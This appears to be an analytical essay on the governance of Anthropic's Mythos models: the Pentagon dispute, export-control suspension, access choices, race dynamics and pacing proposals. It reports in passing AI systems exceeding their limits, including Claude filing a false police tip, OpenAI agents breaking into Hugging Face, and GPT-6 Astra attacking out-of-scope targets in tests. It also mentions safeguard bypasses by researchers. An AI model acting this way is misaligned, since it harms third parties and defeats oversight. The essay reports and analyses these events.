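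In October, Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees roughly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its findings without approval, apart from limited redactions. This makes it harder for Anthropic to leave a flattering account uncorrected until it chooses to correct it, as it could between July and September.

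The same month, Anthropic disclosed less serious incidents, in which Claude had sent police a false tip about a murder and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on an American government website. The government then told AI companies to notify the people affected by such incidents and repair the damage, according to The Insider, a Russian news site that relayed Bloomberg's report. Such a duty would also apply to less careful developers, whose victims cannot rely on voluntary disclosure.

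## One private firm decides who gets access

Even if Anthropic had prevented every theft and accident, people could still object that nobody outside the company chose it to hold a model like Claude Mythos Preview. The objection has four parts, which call for different remedies:

- Anthropic holds the means to attack nearly everyone's software.
- It chooses which companies and countries get protection first.
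- It sells the remedy for a danger that it announces.
- Anthropic, or a government with power over it, could use the capability for its own ends.

### Attack tools in private hands

Anthropic claimed to have found serious flaws in every major operating system and browser, and few organisations of any kind have ever held so many unpublished flaws. On the day Anthropic announced the model, the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote that a private company now had "incredibly powerful zero-day exploits of almost every software project" people had heard of, as Platformer reported. This was slightly too strong, because the model had written exploits for only some of the flaws.

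When the National Security Agency wants to keep a flaw secret, other departments can object and outvote it. No outside board has that power over Anthropic. The company wants maintainers to fix the flaws, so it has much less reason than a spy agency to keep them secret. But a maintainer who thinks Anthropic is reporting flaws in the wrong order, or telling the wrong people first, can only complain to Anthropic.

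*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes how people with exclusive access to advanced AI could use it to gain political power. People who seize power illegally have usually needed help from many others, such as soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse or warn the public. Sufficiently capable AI systems could do much of what those helpers did. If only a few people control the best systems, they may be able to plan, spy and hack on a scale that nobody else can match, with hardly any accomplices. As one remedy, Davidson and colleagues suggest sharing such capabilities with several independent parties.

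A secret hacking campaign used to need a team of experts, any of whom might expose it. With Mythos Preview, engineers without security training got a working exploit overnight. Fewer people would now have to agree to misuse the capability, so fewer would be able to stop it. Mythos Preview was still far from being able to replace an army, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic has deliberately used it against anyone.

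OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to matching Mythos Preview within about three weeks of Mythos Preview's announcement. This weakens the premise that building a capability first gives defenders a lead, but it was good for accountability because Anthropic was nearly alone with the capability for only a short time. A longer lead would give defenders more time, but it would also leave one company unmatched for longer. People who hope for a long lead therefore have more reason to want outside control over the company that holds it.

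### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the American military began before Mythos Preview and concerned Claude models in general. The company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two sides then failed to agree on how the Pentagon could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

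In February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The label allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and stops contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. It does not ban Claude from the rest of the government.

The Pentagon relied on two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. She saw no basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model.

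On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the department considered authorised. The majority did not question Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the legal test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers. Anthropic said it was considering a further review.

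People who worry about concentrated power can draw opposite lessons from this. An unelected company tried to limit what an elected government's armed forces could do with its product, and it could later refuse something the public wants. But its refusal was also a check on the government, because if the Pentagon had owned the models, no outside supplier could have refused to support mass surveillance.

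The dispute may also have weakened public oversight of Mythos Preview when it mattered most. In April, Anthropic told Platformer it had offered to help the government evaluate the model, but Platformer could not tell whether officials were accepting the offer. Anthropic later said it had worked closely with several departments for the ten weeks up to 30 June, so this work began around two weeks after the announcement.

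### The June directive

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, the Commerce Department ordered it by letter to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees, and that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

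The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon was also a launch partner in Project Glasswing, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the method could help make a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the method had revealed only a few minor flaws that were already known.

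Anthropic published its evidence on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which reports that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate how to exploit one of them. All eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

If these results are right, the government withdrew a model for something that people could also do with many other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but the government published no competing evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision was based on a risk evaluation, according to S&P Global (2026). He said another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was responsible for such assessments.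 According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

### Whether using a model is an export

National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Such a letter takes effect without public consultation, and Kessler said it also did not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

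Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law fits the order. One rule the department cited concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered all foreign nationals. The department did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

The harder legal question is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner types a question and reads the answer. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. This rule would probably apply to a foreign employee who handles the model's weights. But an ordinary user never receives the weights, and the department has previously treated cloud computing as a service that these rules do not cover.

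The government could answer that a foreign company can acquire some of the technology by training its own model on thousands of Claude's answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because a similar argument would apply to finished computer programs. This rule on exports inside the United States excludes them, even though a skilled person can partly work out how they were written.

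Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the government plausibly had authority over at least the weights, and perhaps over dangerous answers. He was less sure it could cut off all foreign users, and noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. The House would have had little need for the bill if existing law clearly covered such access. A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so the court had little time to settle the question.

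Four members of Congress from both parties sent the department 12 questions on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether it had judged every model by the same standard, who could restore access and what Anthropic would have to do. Under a fair licensing system, a company would know most of this before it released a model.

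### What defenders lost

Alex Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order. SC Media counted 126 signatories within days, including the chief executives of Sophos and VulnCheck. They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" (Defense One, 2026) and warned that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind.

Zack Korman, a co-founder of the security start-up Embroidery, thought the letter contradicted itself. The signatories described Mythos-class models as "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, yet also said that defenders needed them. He pointed out that most defenders could not use Mythos because Project Glasswing restricted access to it. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who also opposed the order, criticised some signatories for playing down a danger they had earlier emphasised.

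The letter makes more sense if it is mainly about Fable 5. A programmer could use that model to find and fix mistakes in new code, while its filters blocked most of the help an attacker would want, so losing it would hurt defenders more than attackers. But if other models were nearly as good, as the signatories said, defenders could switch to those and lose little.

| Users | Model | Access returned | Time without it |
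|---|---|---|---|
| General public | Fable 5 | 1 July | 19 days |
| Approved American companies and agencies | Mythos 5 | From 26 June | At least 14 days |
| Other Glasswing partners, American and foreign | Mythos 5 | Still waiting on 30 June | At least 18 days |

The defenders could not easily spare this time. The weights of GLM-5.3, a roughly comparable open model, were due only 80 days after the release of Mythos 5. The approved American organisations lost at least a sixth of that period and the other partners more than a fifth. However, the order did not cover Anthropic's earlier models, so partners could presumably keep working with Mythos Preview. The order did much less damage to their defences than a ban on all such models would have.

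### How the suspension ended

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give approved organisations access to Mythos 5. The list of organisations included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He lifted the remaining controls four days later.

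In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The company also promised to give officials earlier access to its most important new models, along with computing power and staff to help test them.

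Anthropic trained a new filter that, in more than 99% of cases, blocked the method Amazon had found. The filter also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Defenders who used Fable 5 therefore got back a slightly less useful model, and by Anthropic's account, attackers could already use other models to do what the filter blocked.

The company also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate methods of getting round safeguards. Ratings would depend on how much ability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the method helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. The Amazon method would score low on ability gained if Anthropic's tests were accurate. Agreed ratings could make it harder for a government to overreact or for a company to dismiss a serious problem, but officials would use the system to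 judge the same companies that are drafting it.

### Who had the final say

The directive was a partial answer to the accountability objection, because it showed that Anthropic did not have final authority over who used its models in 2026. The government could switch them off within hours and then choose which organisations regained access. Bove suggested that the risk of this happening again could interfere with Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public.

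But government control was hardly more accountable than the company's. Lutnick gave the order in a private letter, based on evidence the public could not see. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes Shakeel Hashim, who objected that the order did not rest on any formal testing process or agreed thresholds. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon, which made it easy to suspect a grudge. A company's competitors could also try to get its model withdrawn this way, since nobody outside the government could check an official's reasons.

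The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), and OpenAI said that such reviews were not sustainable. An executive order of 2 June had told officials to set up a voluntary system in which developers could share models with the government up to 30 days before release and work with it to choose trusted early users. In July, Kessler said that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the system. The system is not very voluntary if companies that stay out of it may lose their products.

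Anthropic did not object to government control in principle. Days before the directive, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). If Congress creates such a power, it can also specify what evidence an official needs and how a company can appeal.

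The government's power to block access also did not give it control over how Anthropic's staff used the models. Lutnick could decide whether a French power company got Mythos 5, but this gave him no information about what the staff were doing with it. Finding that out requires access inside the company, which six METR employees have had since October. Their access is an improvement, but Anthropic granted it voluntarily.

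### Who came last

All 11 of Project Glasswing's launch partners were American. This choice has a good practical defence, because a hospital in Kenya can install the same Windows update as one in Kansas. But the Kenyan hospital may also depend on a local company's records system, which Microsoft won't check. Early access therefore favoured the makers of widely shared software, while countries with their own systems for banking, tax or health had to wait.

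Even after Anthropic expanded the project in June, most countries had no organisation in it. The directive then cut off the foreign partners, and the government approved a group of American organisations first. Axios wrote that allies' cyber capabilities had suffered. An allied government now had to consider that Washington could take away its best defensive tool even if Anthropic wanted it to keep access.

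Small open-source projects had a different problem. Their maintainers could apply for access through a separate programme, and Anthropic scanned many projects itself, so a lone volunteer could benefit without being a partner. But the volunteer received reports without the staff a large company has to deal with them. The $4 million that Anthropic gave to open-source security in April works out at about $5,900 for each of the 680 projects that had received its reports by November, which would pay for little programming. (Anthropic did not divide the money this way.)

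By autumn, the three-level verification programme and the free scans for open-source projects had greatly widened access. But a European power company that wants to test its own network at the highest level needs approval from Anthropic, a foreign company. It probably needs the American government's approval too, because Anthropic reviews those applications with the government.

Anthropic chose which security companies could build its best models into their products, and their rivals had to use something weaker. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its May funding round, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, so a delayed release could cost its owners a great deal. Like Anthropic, drug companies sell remedies for dangers they publicise, but a regulator checks their claims and decides whether they can sell the product. In April 2026, no American regulator routinely did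 this for AI models. British testers confirmed much of what Anthropic said about Mythos Preview, which makes the company's warning credible, but they had no say over the model's price, its customers or when it went on sale.

### Other ways to decide

People who reject Anthropic's role have to say who should take it over. The main alternatives differ in how quickly defenders would get help, how well the people in charge would understand the technology, and whether those affected would have a say.

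| Arrangement | Speed | Competence | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer decides | High | High | Low |
| Government laboratory | Uncertain | High in testing, unproven in building frontier models | Moderate at home, low abroad |
| International body | Low at first | Would have to be built | Highest, if many countries join |
| Independent body | Moderate | Depends on its access to the model | Moderate to high |
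| Access licensed by law | High once rules exist | Depends on the regulator | High at home |
| Open release | Highest | Each user must supply their own | Disputed |

A government laboratory would be answerable to elected politicians, at least in principle. American and British institutes have already shown that officials can test these models well, but not that they can build them. A government that took over a company's model would also still be competing with other states. For example, the NSA kept the flaw behind EternalBlue secret for more than five years because it was so useful for spying. A laboratory would need to keep the people who repair flaws strictly separate from the people who use them, and the Pentagon dispute suggests that parts of the government would resist such limits.

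An international body would give other countries a say, which no purely American arrangement can do. But it would be slow to set up, and a head start may last only five or six months. It would also depend on the United States for as long as the models ran there. In June, the Commerce Department barred even Anthropic's own foreign employees from using Mythos 5 without a licence, so it seems unlikely that the department would have accepted a foreign inspector.

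Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with members from companies and the public sector might be best placed to run work like Project Glasswing in the medium term. Such a body could choose the partners and set the order of repairs while Anthropic kept the model's weights. The non-profit IBBIS, which controls access to the sensitive data from Microsoft's DNA-screening study, is a small working example. But IBBIS holds the data itself, while a body that relied on Anthropic's computers could lose access to the model if the company disagreed with it. As of early December, Anthropic still decided on applications itself.

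Licensed access would change the current system the least, because Anthropic already has three levels of access. A law could require every developer of such models to use similar levels, publish the criteria, answer applications by a deadline and allow appeals to someone outside the company. It could also reserve places for foreign hospitals and small open-source projects. The law would need to limit officials as well as companies. In June, the government in effect ran a licensing system without published criteria or a deadline, and many defenders lost access to a useful model for more than two weeks.

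Open release would end the firm's control over who gets access, and no official could withdraw the model, but the release itself is also one company's decision. Z.ai alone chose when to publish GLM-5.3's weights, and the people whose software the model could attack had no more say than they had over Project Glasswing. They had less protection afterwards than under Glasswing, because a company can correct a bad choice of partners but cannot recall a published model.

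For a head start of a few months, licensed access with outside appeals looks like the best of these options. It keeps the model with people who already know how to run it, and it would address the complaint about who gets protection first. An independent body could hear the appeals and later take over choosing the partners. Licensing does much less to reduce the danger that a company or government will secretly use the capability for itself. Reducing that danger requires inspectors inside the organisation who can publish their findings without its permission.

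## Whether building first speeds up the race

Race neutrality, the last of the six premises, concerns how soon dangerous models arrive. It holds even if a careful developer speeds up its rivals a little, as long as building first gives defenders more time than it takes away.

In Anthropic's case, even a small speed-up of the race would cancel the benefit of giving defenders a head start. The company started in 2021, about five years before it announced Claude Mythos Preview, and the first Glasswing partners had about five months with the model before GLM-5.3's weights came out. If competition from Anthropic made the whole field just 8% faster over those five years, GLM-5.3 arrived about five months earlier than it would have otherwise. Five months with a strong defensive tool are worth more than five ordinary months, so the speed-up needed to cancel the benefit is probably somewhat higher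 than 8%. Nobody has measured how much Anthropic sped up the field. Holden Karnofsky expected progress to slow only slightly if everyone who shared his fears left the industry, but a slight slowdown might be as large as 8%.

### What Anthropic said about the frontier

Anthropic wrote in its 2023 statement that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It had also held back the first version of Claude.

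Some people recall being given stronger assurances in private. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, believed the company had committed not to advance the frontier. Nishad Singh, a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which also invested, reportedly had the same impression. The writer Gwern Branwen discussed the policy with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in October 2022. Branwen understood that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only second-best ones, letting someone else raise the public standard first.

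The first two public versions of Claude fitted this description. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said advanced the frontier, and its later models have regularly done the same. When a critic raised this with Anthropic employees, some answered that not advancing the frontier had never been an explicit commitment, only something the company had generally tried to do at the time.

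No written promise has become public, so the only evidence is what people remember. Three people remember the same thing, which makes a simple misunderstanding less likely, though Amodei may have been describing a current strategy that they took for a lasting one. Critics reasonably complain that Anthropic never announced a change. The change matters more to the race than whether anyone broke a promise, because a company that regularly takes the lead gives its rivals a new target each time, whereas releasing only second-best models would put little pressure on them.

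Anthropic partly returned to the older policy with Mythos Preview, which it kept from the public for nine weeks. But it announced the model's abilities immediately, which gave defenders a warning they needed and also showed rivals what they could now aim for.

### The end of the pledge to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for what its models could do. Critics say later versions quietly removed several related promises, including promises to plan for a pause and to define the safeguards for the next level of danger before training models at the current level.

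Version 3 of Anthropic's policy dropped the pledge itself. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies on published safety plans and risk reports. It took effect on 24 February, the day Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview, though no public evidence connects the two events.

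Anthropic reasoned that if one company pauses alone, less careful developers set the pace. This argument again relies on the inevitability premise, which gained some support that spring when GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview.

But a pledge to pause is most useful when rivals are close, because that is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. The new condition releases Anthropic from pausing in that situation. OpenAI had adopted a similar clause in April 2025, when it said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. If every company's caution depends on the others', one careless developer can lower the standard for all of them.

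### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how competition can lead developers to neglect safety. In their model, n teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down:

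score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster.

Each team chooses the level of safety that is best for it, given what the others choose. If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, every team chooses s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1. If everyone knows everything, the most capable team wins and its safety depends on its lead over the second team:

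safety of the leader = lead / e

The leading team can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. If it took more, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake it.

The table gives the chance of a disaster when μ is 1, calculated from their formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
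| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about where teams stand also adds to the danger. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to take risks, and so does a leading team that knows a rival is close.

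On this model, founding another AI company is a mistake even if its founders care about safety. With full information and an enmity of 1, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 75%. Armstrong and colleagues recommend that teams merge, whereas Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a competitor.

The model treats all teams as caring equally about safety, but the case for building first depends on one team caring more. To adapt the model, suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1, and the leader is ahead by 0.1. If both race, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. If the leader instead insists on complete safety, the rival can win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.9, and the chance of disaster is about 10%. The careful team loses the race, but the risk is much lower because the rival has to give up only a little safety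 to win.

This counts against Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge, but a different lead can easily reverse the result. If the lead is 0.8, the rival has to cut its safety to 0.2 to win, so the leader's insistence raises the risk from 20% to 80%. The calculation also assumes that the rival reduces safety no more than it must. Anthropic is worried about developers who would take few precautions even without competition, and losing to one of them would be far worse.

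The model also assumes that the race ends when someone wins, and that nobody else's AI matters after that. This may be true of a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), but it poorly describes AI systems that can hack, which arrive one after another from several companies.

### Signs that rivals copy the leader

Anthropic's theory is that a careful company can improve its competitors' behaviour. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "Race to the Top". He says that when new employees choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

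He also says that a leading company has more influence over the others, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote he adds that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is behind. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, responds that a company that can raise standards from second place doesn't need to lead. He argues that by leading as well as raising standards, Anthropic encourages its rivals to copy both its speed and its safety practices, and he thinks even the best of those practices are badly inadequate.

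AI companies have copied each other several times. OpenAI published a framework for dangerous capabilities in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's scaling policy, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. After Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, OpenAI restricted its own hacking model. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Sam Altman soon said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

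The last example is the clearest because Altman was explicitly answering Amodei. The others could have several causes, such as pressure from governments or a company's own view of the risks. Copying a policy is also easier than carrying it out. Mowshowitz writes that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both want to protect trade secrets.

Evidence that Anthropic speeds up its rivals is harder to find. GPT-5.5 came too soon after Mythos Preview to be a response to it. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 four months after Mythos Preview was announced, which was enough time to concentrate on hacking, but it may have intended to do so anyway. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so Anthropic's call for a slowdown that September evidently didn't stop Google. But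 Google has products to sell and would probably have released the models whether Anthropic was ahead or behind.

A company's effect on the race probably builds up over years, through the investors it attracts, the customers it takes and the standard each release sets, so it can't be seen in any single response by a rival. Examples of copying are easier to see, so the evidence looks more favourable to Anthropic than it is.

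### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a second case of a company reaching a hazardous capability and restricting it. OpenAI first treated a model as having High hacking ability in February 2026. On 1 September, it rated Astra Critical, the highest level, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. Under the company's framework, a model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

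OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. The release began on 3 September, two days after the rating. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

OpenAI had restricted at least one hacking model before this one, and it also published a rating that was bound to worry governments and customers. Both suggest that restricted access has become a norm among the leading American companies.

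However, OpenAI had once presented a Critical rating as a much more serious obstacle. Under the framework it published in April 2025, the company was to halt further development at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In 2026, it specified safeguards and released a version of Astra within a month of its warning. The release does not necessarily break the rule, because the rating describes what Astra can do without safeguards, and the public version has them. But the public's protection depends on filters, and British testers needed only six hours to get around those on GPT-5.5.

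Britain's AI Security Institute also tested Astra before its release, with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. The Next Web reported that in 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its task without being asked. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Keeping the strongest functions from most users offers little protection from a model that may attack outsiders while its developer is testing it.

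So a norm has spread about who may use a dangerous model, but the threshold for building one has not held. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI treated a record level of hacking ability as a reason to stop making stronger models. OpenAI showed more restraint with Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, it shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Giving up a finished product is costly, but OpenAI did so because of the model's behaviour, not its hacking ability.

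### Amodei's call to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He linked the phrase "pacing the frontier" to an open letter that employees of AI companies had published in July.

Two developments had changed his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

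He proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Under the second, companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and evaluators would confirm that they had.

Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about serious dangers. He considered current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This view fits Anthropic's original argument that safety research needs capable models. But it also removes much of the original reason for building stronger ones, because safety researchers do not urgently need them if current models can keep them busy for years.

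Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, but governments did not. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Musk's support was limited. According to Outlook India, he said that research was unlikely to slow down, but that companies could keep new abilities from the public.

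### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one, which would give people time to study the new model.

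Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

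These measures were partly a response to evidence about Anthropic's own speed. Earlier that month, METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If that is right, a leading company that uses its best model for research can pull further ahead, and rivals have a stronger reason to do the same.

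Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants development to stop, thought 14 days was absurdly short. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) assumes that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach the most dangerous level, which he considers optimistic. Six 14-day waits would total only 84 days. The waits Amodei wants in law would total 12 to 18 months, which is a serious delay, so Häggström's criticism applies much better to what Anthropic does now than to what it proposes for everyone.

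Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot verify the delay because they never saw Anthropic's original schedule. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing for investors, before its shares began trading on 19 November. The article concedes that a false statement there could have had legal consequences, so Anthropic probably did delay something. METR's employees inside the company could in principle confirm when pretraining starts.

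A delay of six weeks is still more than most companies have volunteered. Amodei called it very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He had also said in October that holding back Mythos from February to June probably used up much of Anthropic's lead of several months. Anthropic would have spent some of the time between February and June on testing anyway. But the two delays suggest that it will give up some of its lead for safety, even after dropping its pledge to pause.

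OpenAI made its own proposal hours after Amodei's. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how far AI may surpass people. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. OpenAI would measure progress partly by how well a model predicts the next word of a text, although its chief scientist admits such scores are hard to compare between companies. The proposal leaves open who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

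Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI's training pause in September set it back against its competitors, and that without shared standards a company that slows down cannot know whether the others are doing the same. In the race model, where teams cannot make binding agreements, information makes competition more dangerous. But companies that agree to slow down need information about each other, because none will keep to the agreement without a way to check on the others.

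### Leading while asking for limits

Amodei comes close to rejecting the build-first argument when he denies that the Race to the Top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". But his company followed that argument closely when it handled Mythos Preview.

Asking for limits on everyone is consistent with that argument. If all companies slow down equally, the careful developer keeps the lead it needs and defenders get more time for repairs. It would lose that lead by slowing down alone. A company can therefore keep building while it campaigns for a law, much as a country can keep its weapons while it negotiates a disarmament treaty.

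However, the call for a law weakens the argument that others will build dangerous AI anyway. If Congress can slow OpenAI and Google, the pace of American development is a political choice, and the argument applies mainly to China. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and estimates of the lag in hacking are four to seven months. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, two 60-day waits could use up a four-month lead. Amodei therefore wants tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and stronger protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

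A slowdown could also protect the leader's business. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would let those companies keep others out. He also thought Amodei had said too little about controlling the officials who would enforce the rules. Anthropic does have a commercial motive, since it raised $81.3 billion when it went public. But Amodei's waiting period would apply to companies with frontier models, including his own, so it would be a poor way to keep small competitors out.

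Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. A company that builds dangerous capabilities only because others would build them first should welcome such an agreement. Amodei calls a pause undesirable as well as infeasible, citing the danger of authoritarian states getting ahead, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. Only the first of these reasons would disappear if everyone paused. Anthropic's case for building at the frontier therefore depends on more than what its rivals will do, and someone who accepts the build-first argument can still reject the other two reasons.
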